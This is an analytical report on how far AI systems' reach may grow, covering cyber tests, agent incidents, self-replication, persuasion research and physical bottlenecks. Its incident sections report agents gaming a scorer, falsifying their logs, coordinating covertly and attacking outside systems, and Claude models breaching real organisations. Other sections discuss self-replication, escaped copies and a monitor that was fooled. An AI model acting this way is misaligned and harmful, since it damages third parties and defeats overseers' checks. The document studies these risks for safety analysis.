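In his 2014 book, Bostrom based his argument partly on hardware speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. But a large language model needs many billions of operations to produce one word, so clock speed is a poor guide to how fast it finishes a job. The best agent in the UK government's latest hacking tests typically took 15 hours.

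Genewein and colleagues note that extra computing power can make each chain of reasoning run faster or let more chains run in parallel. Parallel chains help most when there are many places to look, as in a search for flaws in a large program, and less when each step depends on the result of the last.

Kaj Sotala pointed out in a 2012 paper on the advantages of digital minds that people could copy a skilled digital worker like any other software. Extra copies help more if they fail for different reasons. If one copy has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 100 copies with independent chances have a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once, while 100 copies that reason identically still have only a 1 per cent chance. Copies of a language model fall in between, because randomness in their output varies their reasoning but they all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

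Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, puts more emphasis on how identical models share knowledge. He compares them to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. The comparison applies to training, when copies can pool the adjustments to their weights. Most agents in use today have fixed weights, so they share what they find by writing it down, as people do.

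Written records also have a limit that pooled weights don't. Genewein and colleagues warn that an agent may not be able to learn from another agent's decisions just by watching them. A log might show that an action came before a success but not what the agent knew when it chose that action, so another agent reading the log could easily mistake a coincidence for a cause.

Neil Lawrence argues that narrow communication channels have a benefit. Because people think far more than they can say, they have to build compact models of the world and of each other. A machine that can send everything might not need such abstractions, and so might not form them. Language models seem to have picked up many human abstractions from text, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

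### A model's weights at the speed of speech

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second in all of them, because people speak more slowly in languages whose syllables carry more information. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the preceding text makes it easy to guess. The figure for speech is higher partly because Coupé's method takes much less context into account.

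Computers are enormously faster. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up

70 billion × 16 = 1.12 trillion bits

A 400-gigabit link, a fast connection used in data centres, carries 400 billion bits a second and could transfer the whole model in about 3 seconds. That is roughly ten billion times as fast as speech, which at 39 bits a second would take about 900 years. At 10 bits a second, the transfer would take about 3,500 years.

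This comparison is misleading because a bit of a model's weights is not a unit of knowledge. A network's weights take up as much space before training, when they are random and contain no knowledge, as they do afterward. Engineers can also often round each weight to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size with little loss of performance.

The recipient must also be able to use the weights. A weight has meaning only in its place in a particular network, so a model with a different design can't use them. Even two networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting points, usually arrange what they learn differently, and averaging their weights tends to produce a network that works poorly. Different companies' models therefore have to communicate through text or other outputs.

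Reading speed is a fairer comparison. A person needs about seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words. If a model takes one second, it reads about 25,000 times as fast. That advantage is huge, but 400,000 times smaller than the ratio between the link and speech. Reading speed also doesn't measure whether a model can get something done on somebody else's computer, so evaluators have to test that separately.

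### An unaided break-in on a test network

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI models can get into them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. No model had got through all 32 steps until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so, in results that the institute published in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

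That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a route in for models to find. The institute then built a harder one called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It took five months to build, followed many standard defensive practices and had no deliberate route in.

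The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models cost about $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of reliability on this network, although a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would get the same result about one time in twenty.

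Both models also did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its test networks before. This matters because defenders can prepare much more easily for known techniques than for new ones.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers disabled the safeguards that apply to public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they were effectively intruders who already had a foothold. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching for and responding to intruders.

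The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute calls the results a floor because better instructions or more time might have improved them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with a larger budget, so the gap between it and the Astra models could be smaller than it appears in the table.

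Results are more mixed in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither solved any in the top category, "elite". A model that succeeds every time on one hardened network can therefore still fail on most of the difficult targets.

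In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. Later models exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy. A model qualifies for this level if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability. Irregular's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra, at least, is still some way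 from having the first.

### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

The clearest evidence about many agents acting together comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, using several models, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

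The trouble started when some of the agents, which had unknowingly received impossible tasks, looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message, and they soon divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of their assignments on. METR sampled the records of 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

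Some agents ran experiments that risked making them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. The group reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone. The agents were separate, ran on several different models, and coordinated through written messages rather than high-speed sharing of weights.

The group also badly misjudged how its answers would be checked. Within hours it had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task, but the agents believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully at the start. Instead, hundreds of them spent days planning how to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of those plans. They also studied how to falsify their own records.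 About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

In *OpenAI agent goes rogue in ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (Zilber, 2026), OpenAI's early explanation is that a model was so "hyperfocused" on its assignment that it tried to steal the benchmark's answers. METR, which saw far more of the agents' reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. In both accounts the agents were pursuing a good score, not power or freedom. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

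METR's investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad facts probably don't depend on the agents' reading, since the messages survive, but figures such as the 7 per cent could be somewhat off.

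One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. It is strong evidence that isolation can fail and that large groups of agents can organise themselves without being told to. It is weaker evidence that they can keep operating for long. Although the agents had reached other computers, they were still running on OpenAI's. Their activity peaked on 11 July and fell sharply after many of their runs ended early the next day, for reasons METR could not establish.

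### Four incidents at Anthropic

The incidents Anthropic has disclosed each involved a single agent. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth case, from January, and then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity without finding another as serious.

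All four incidents happened during hacking exercises that the same outside firm had built. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents consist of seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of add-on code for Python, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then entered a real security company's database. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

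In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it instead attributed the attacks to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

In experiments, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It became much less likely to go ahead when researchers added clues that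 it had no permission.

In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models took severely harmful actions less often, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. These findings don't cover a separate incident that the UK institute reported in August. In that incident, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

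All these incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so models would probably behave this way less often in ordinary work. Models may also be capable of more than these incidents show, because none of the agents were trying to spread or to remain on the systems they reached.

### Copying itself and staying alive

To keep operating, an agent would need computers to run on. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats self-replication, when an AI system copies itself onto other computers without human help, as one of its main risk areas. The Institute tests models on simplified versions of this task.

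The institute published one set of these tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. It divides self-replication into four stages: getting money and computers, getting a copy of the weights, starting the copy on a new machine and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts at a task. When only the hardest versions counted, this was true of 9 groups. Models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. The researchers concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

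Today's models are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so those scores are only a historical baseline. The success rates for separate stages also overstate how often a model would complete the whole chain. If failures were independent, a model that passed each of the four stages 80 per cent of the time would complete all four about 41 per cent of the time.

The Mythos 5 incident is weak evidence that obtaining money is one of the difficult stages. The model wanted to pay for a service and looked for money, but found none it could use. It eventually completed its plan without paying, which would have been harder if it had needed a large amount of computing power.

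### Access that people hand over

An AI agent doesn't need to hack into an account if the user has given it access. Companies now sell personal agents that can read a person's email, fill in forms and spend money through accounts the person has connected. For most people, an AI system is much more likely to gain access this way than through a hacking attack. Such an agent can do whatever its user can do, so one that belongs to a company's network administrator has far greater reach than one that books restaurants.

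Opus 4.7 mistakenly treated a system as a permitted target because it could reach it. A personal agent that made the same assumption would be using valid passwords, so nothing about its activity would look like a break-in. Another risk is that an agent that reads email may mistake text in a stranger's message for an instruction from its user.

These permissions give one company's models a very large number of connections but don't make them a single actor. Each agent normally works for one person and can't access the others' information. Users can also disconnect their accounts, and the company can withdraw a faulty model from everyone at once. But the Hugging Face case is a reason not to rely too heavily on this separation, because OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be separate. How well agents might persuade users to grant more access is a separate question.

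### Defenders have the same models

Attackers were slow to make much use of these abilities. CircleID describes a spying campaign in September 2025 that used Anthropic's Claude Code against 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

A year later, in September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Attackers were using models, including cheap, capable open ones, to do familiar things faster and more persistently. So original research of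 the kind the Astra models did on Zero Energy was not yet common in real attacks.

The same abilities help people find and repair flaws. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand Linux flaws of a single type. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes weekly sessions in which specialists used the leading models to search the British government's public code for unknown flaws.

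In the long run this could favour defence, because only the owners of a program can search it for flaws before its release. In the short run it will probably favour attack, because an attacker can let an agent try almost anything, while a hospital that lets one rewrite its live systems risks an outage. A fix also protects only the organisations that install it, and many take months. For these reasons, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

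Developers' own safeguards are another defence. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals offer no protection when a company runs a model internally without them, as happened in both the Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents. Monitoring might help more in such cases. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated.

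### Dependence on data centres

An AI agent can act on a distant computer without running on it. In all these incidents, the agents sent commands across the internet while the models behind them stayed in data centres that people operated. Anyone who could stop the run could therefore stop the agent, but could not undo what it had already done. A malicious package, for example, remains on the machines that installed it.

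Moving the model is much harder than moving a small malicious program. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 140 gigabytes. It would cross the fast link in 3 seconds, but running it at full precision would require at least two typical AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and an ordinary office computer could not run it at a useful speed. The leading models are probably much larger. An escaped copy would therefore have to find specialised machines, which are expensive, use a lot of power and belong to companies that would notice unauthorised use.

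This limit is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because no developer can switch off every copy. It also weakens as efficiency improves. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing resources needed for a fixed AI workload fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, in three years a system that needs 64 chips today would need the equivalent of one. But defenders would also have better models by then, and the outcome of a contest depends on how the two sides compare at the time.

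An agent could also depend on people who want it to keep running. A criminal group might pay for its machines, or a company might be reluctant to shut down a system that earned it money. People would still control the data centres in both cases, but they might not use that control to stop the agent.

### What would show durable reach

The institute's next version of Zero Energy will test breaking into a network separately from moving around inside it, by starting some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside. A test of lasting access would also need a security team defending the network with models as good as the attacker's. The testers would record how soon the team noticed the intruder. They would then let the team change passwords, install fixes and rebuild machines, and measure how many days the agent kept any access.

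A harder version of the test would stop the agent's original run and see whether any copies kept running elsewhere. It would have to take place on a sealed imitation of the internet, where computing power costs money and providers check who their customers are. To pass, the agent would need to have started copies that could pay for their own computing power.

The result would depend on a reproduction number, as in Burtsev's model of self-improvement, but here it would be the average number of new copies each copy starts before defenders remove it. If each copy started three others a day and defenders took eight hours on average to find and remove it, it would leave one successor, and the population would stay the same size. If defenders took a day, each copy would leave three, and the population would grow until it ran out of suitable machines. If they took four hours, the population would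 die out. Break-in tests such as Zero Energy measure how fast an agent can get into a network, but not how fast a copy could start others or how quickly defenders would remove it.

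## Whether AI influence over people and the physical world grows as fast

An agent that has broken into a computer still needs people or machines to act for it in the physical world. In text conversations, AI systems now change strangers' minds more effectively than champion debaters, but an eight-week experiment on everyday chatbot use found very little effect. Influence over the physical world has further limits, because much of it depends on manual labor and processes that take a fixed time.

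### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The average persuasive condition moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people kept about 40 per cent of the change.

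Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also used a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. An earlier study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, examined only short written messages.

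If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and each tenfold increase adds 1.6 points to the average persuasive effect, that effect would take about six years to double. By comparison, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling in under five months. Better training methods could speed up the gains in persuasion, but the effect can't keep doubling because it is measured on a scale that ends at 100.

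Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It worked 27 per cent better than a plain instruction to be persuasive, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that an instruction to use facts and evidence made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. It also found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for campaign-style videos. However, the videos lasted a minute at most, so people spent much less time with them.

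Tailoring arguments to the individual matters less than many people feared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing with it more were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64 per cent of comparisons that weren't ties. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with these facts than without them, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error, so it remains unclear whether the facts helped. In much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added only about 0.4 points.

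Accuracy tends to fall as models become more persuasive. About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate overall, but when researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

### Beating champion debaters

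Bandwidth explains most of AI's persuasive advantage over skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

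The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were true, and people could barely tell which partners had made things up.

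This advantage can grow only a little further, because people have to read the replies. In a typical conversation, the AI's replies came to about 1,900 words, which take roughly eight minutes to read. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A model that wrote ten times as much would mostly produce text that nobody read, so a more capable model would have to choose better arguments rather than add more of them.

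The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

An agent seeking people's help would need them to act, not just agree with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

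The methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for a petition but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. Experiments on opinions may therefore be weak evidence of how well an AI could recruit helpers, because recruiting would probably involve looking for sympathisers instead of converting opponents.

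In the contest between AI and professionals, participants could also give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The donations were real, but the stakes were tiny, and neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can persuade people as easily when the stakes are high, such as getting a bank employee to approve a fraudulent transfer.

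### From one person to a population

Participants in these studies had agreed to talk about politics and heard from only one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

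The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hints moved them by 0.034. In a hypothetical vote, those shifts would be 21 percentage points and about 1 percentage point, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

The main reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up the policy. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. This explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people whom the arguments did reach. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

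The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect from a determined company. The researchers used ordinary models without extra training in persuasion, kept the hints restrained and tested only one policy. A shift of one percentage point could also decide a close election.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is not dramatically cheaper because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. If 2 per cent of voters had a conversation that worked as well as the one in Velez's study, the overall vote would move by about 0.4 percentage points, even if nobody campaigned in response.

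In practice, somebody usually replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that US campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. If both parties use similar systems, much of the effect should cancel out. This protection would be weaker against a company that supplies both parties' model, since the company could decide which positions the model argues for well.

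### The case for superhuman manipulation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI has outperformed human experts at persuasion in tests but argues that this has not carried over to the real world. He thinks the gap matters for other kinds of work too, because persuasion is a rare case where people can compare test results on a hard-to-score skill with what happens outside the test.

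Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view using a broader definition that includes deception, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe. Linch places current systems between the median person and the median professional, well below the best diplomats or politicians.

Laboratory studies may also underestimate what a dishonest system could do, because ethics rules limit how far researchers can deceive people. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and ranked around the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. In OpenAI's own tests, where contractors rated written arguments, GPT-4o was at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured persuasiveness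 differently, so lying doesn't necessarily explain the gap. The forum's users are also unusually easy to reach because they have asked for opposing arguments.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but it was not reliably more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often. Monitors that count such techniques could therefore miss the most effective attempts.

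None of these experiments supports the claim that an AI could make almost anyone do almost anything, but they are less reassuring about a system that can choose its targets. A political campaign has to influence many people slightly, whereas an agent that needs a door unlocked has to persuade only one person who has the key. If only one person in a thousand would help, an agent that could talk to 100,000 people might find about a hundred helpers, though the other 99,900 would have a chance to report it.

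### What software can reach

Computers already control a lot of physical equipment, so an AI system wouldn't need a robot body to affect it. In December 2015, for example, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the power within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand.

| System | What software can reach | What usually needs people | What takes time |
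|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Switches and generator settings | Repairing lines and building substations | Making a large transformer, often over a year |
| Factory | Machine settings, schedules and orders | Maintenance and refitting production lines | Curing, cooling and safety tests |
| Laboratory | Experiment design and automated equipment | Restocking, repairs and care of patients | Cell growth and the course of a disease |
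| Robots | Movement and navigation | Much of their assembly and repair | Making parts and testing them for wear |
| Supply chain | Orders, payments and routes | Mining, loading and much of the driving | Sea transport and opening new mines |

The second column of the table lists many more ways to stop or damage a system than to expand it. Someone who controls a grid's switches can cut power to a city but can't use them to add a power station. The strong claim about influence requires much more than sabotage, because an AI that destroyed the grid would also cut off its own data centres. It would have to keep the physical economy running or build a replacement.

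### An AI-designed drug and the marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done if intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. An air force gains little from extra pilots if it has no spare planes. Factors such as a lack of data, slow experiments, human rules and the laws of physics can also limit the gains from more intelligence.

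Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is taking much longer to test in people than it took to design. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company said it had a candidate drug in early 2021, about 18 months after starting. It dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

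On that schedule, the design stage takes 1.5 years and everything after it about nine. If an AI does the design work *s* times as fast, the total in years is

1.5/*s* + 9

At the original speed, the total is 10.5 years. Designing ten times faster cuts it to 9.15 years, and infinitely fast design would cut it only to 9. The first tenfold speed-up therefore saves about 16 months, and any further speed-up can save less than two more.

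But biology accounts for only part of the nine years. Phase 3 trials for this disease usually follow each patient's lung function for about a year, which greater intelligence cannot shorten unless doctors find an earlier sign they trust. Much of the remaining time goes on raising money, recruiting patients, analysing data and waiting for regulators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a key US meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI could speed up some of these steps if institutions let it.

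AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test, even if each drug took as long to develop. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield five times as many approvals, though each would still take about nine years. Amodei adds that drugs with large, obvious effects need less testing than drugs that barely work. He expected AI to get around many such limits over time, and thought it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The delays around rentosertib, one early AI-designed drug, don't show how short such delays could become.

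### Hiring hands or building them

The main counterargument is that an AI can use its intelligence to obtain what it lacks. It could hire people to do physical work, and most would need no persuasion beyond a wage. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, although researchers operated the website for it. An AI could also split a suspicious project into harmless-looking jobs for different contractors.

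This makes up for the lack of a body, but the system still depends on people. Workers can strike, talk to the police or ask what they are building, and a large project needs thousands of them. It also needs money, permits and supplies from companies that check their customers. The system could have as much influence as a large company, but governments can shut down large companies.

Robots could remove that dependence. Once robots can build robots, the number of workers no longer depends on how fast people have children. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to do research much faster and argue that this would probably lead to an "industrial explosion", a very rapid expansion of physical production. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then double in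 number about once a year with current physical technology.

About 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and the total was rising by 9 per cent a year. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so matching them one for one would require nine to ten doublings. At 9 per cent a year, that would take more than 75 years, but at one doubling a year it would take less than ten. Robots would also have to become much more versatile, because most of today's are fixed arms that do narrow jobs.

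Fast growth depends on automating nearly every step, as in Amdahl's law. If making a robot takes 100 hours of work and robots can do 95 of them, a fixed human workforce can make at most twenty times as many robots as it could without help, or a little over four doublings. Going further would require automating the last five hours, which probably include the awkward repairs and unusual parts that are hardest for robots.

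MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven. They expect it to accelerate most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. They disagree with people who expect physical bottlenecks to dominate, largely about how long those bottlenecks would last.

### Counting the human hours

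The human hours needed to make each robot, including its parts and the machines that build it, would be a good measure of how long the physical bottlenecks last. If better AI models kept cutting those hours while production grew, the industrial explosion would look more plausible. If the hours fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero, extra intelligence would have reached the limit Amodei described.

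A manufacturer with many similar plants could also test the value of intelligence directly by letting AI plan production at a random half of them, while keeping the workers and machines the same at all of them. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether greater intelligence kept raising output or soon stopped helping. In medicine, regulators could publish how long drugs designed with each generation of AI spend in recruitment, treatment and review, and how many succeed. Faster recruitment and fewer failures would show that AI was overcoming human bottlenecks, while the treatment time would show how much of the delay comes from the disease.

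## How much people can read of a model's internal workings

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, and their methods for working out what some of those activations represent have improved a lot since 2024. Anthropic uses these methods when it assesses new models, and has found problems that were not apparent from the models' answers. But the methods still miss much of what a model computes, and the newest methods produce both true and false statements.

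### More features than units

A layer of a network has a fixed number of units, each holding one activation. Reading a model would be much easier if every unit stood for one thing, such as French text or sarcasm. Some units in image-recognition networks respond mainly to one thing, such as curves or dogs' heads, but such units seem to be rare in language models.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used very small networks to show why. A network can store a feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across many units, and there is room for more directions than units. They call this superposition. Their networks squeezed a list of features *x* into a smaller number of units *h* and then tried to recover the list:

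*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* contains one direction for each feature, *b* is an adjustable constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

A network that has to store three features, A, B and C, in two units can give them directions 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. With *b* at zero, the results are as follows.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered A, B, C |
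|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
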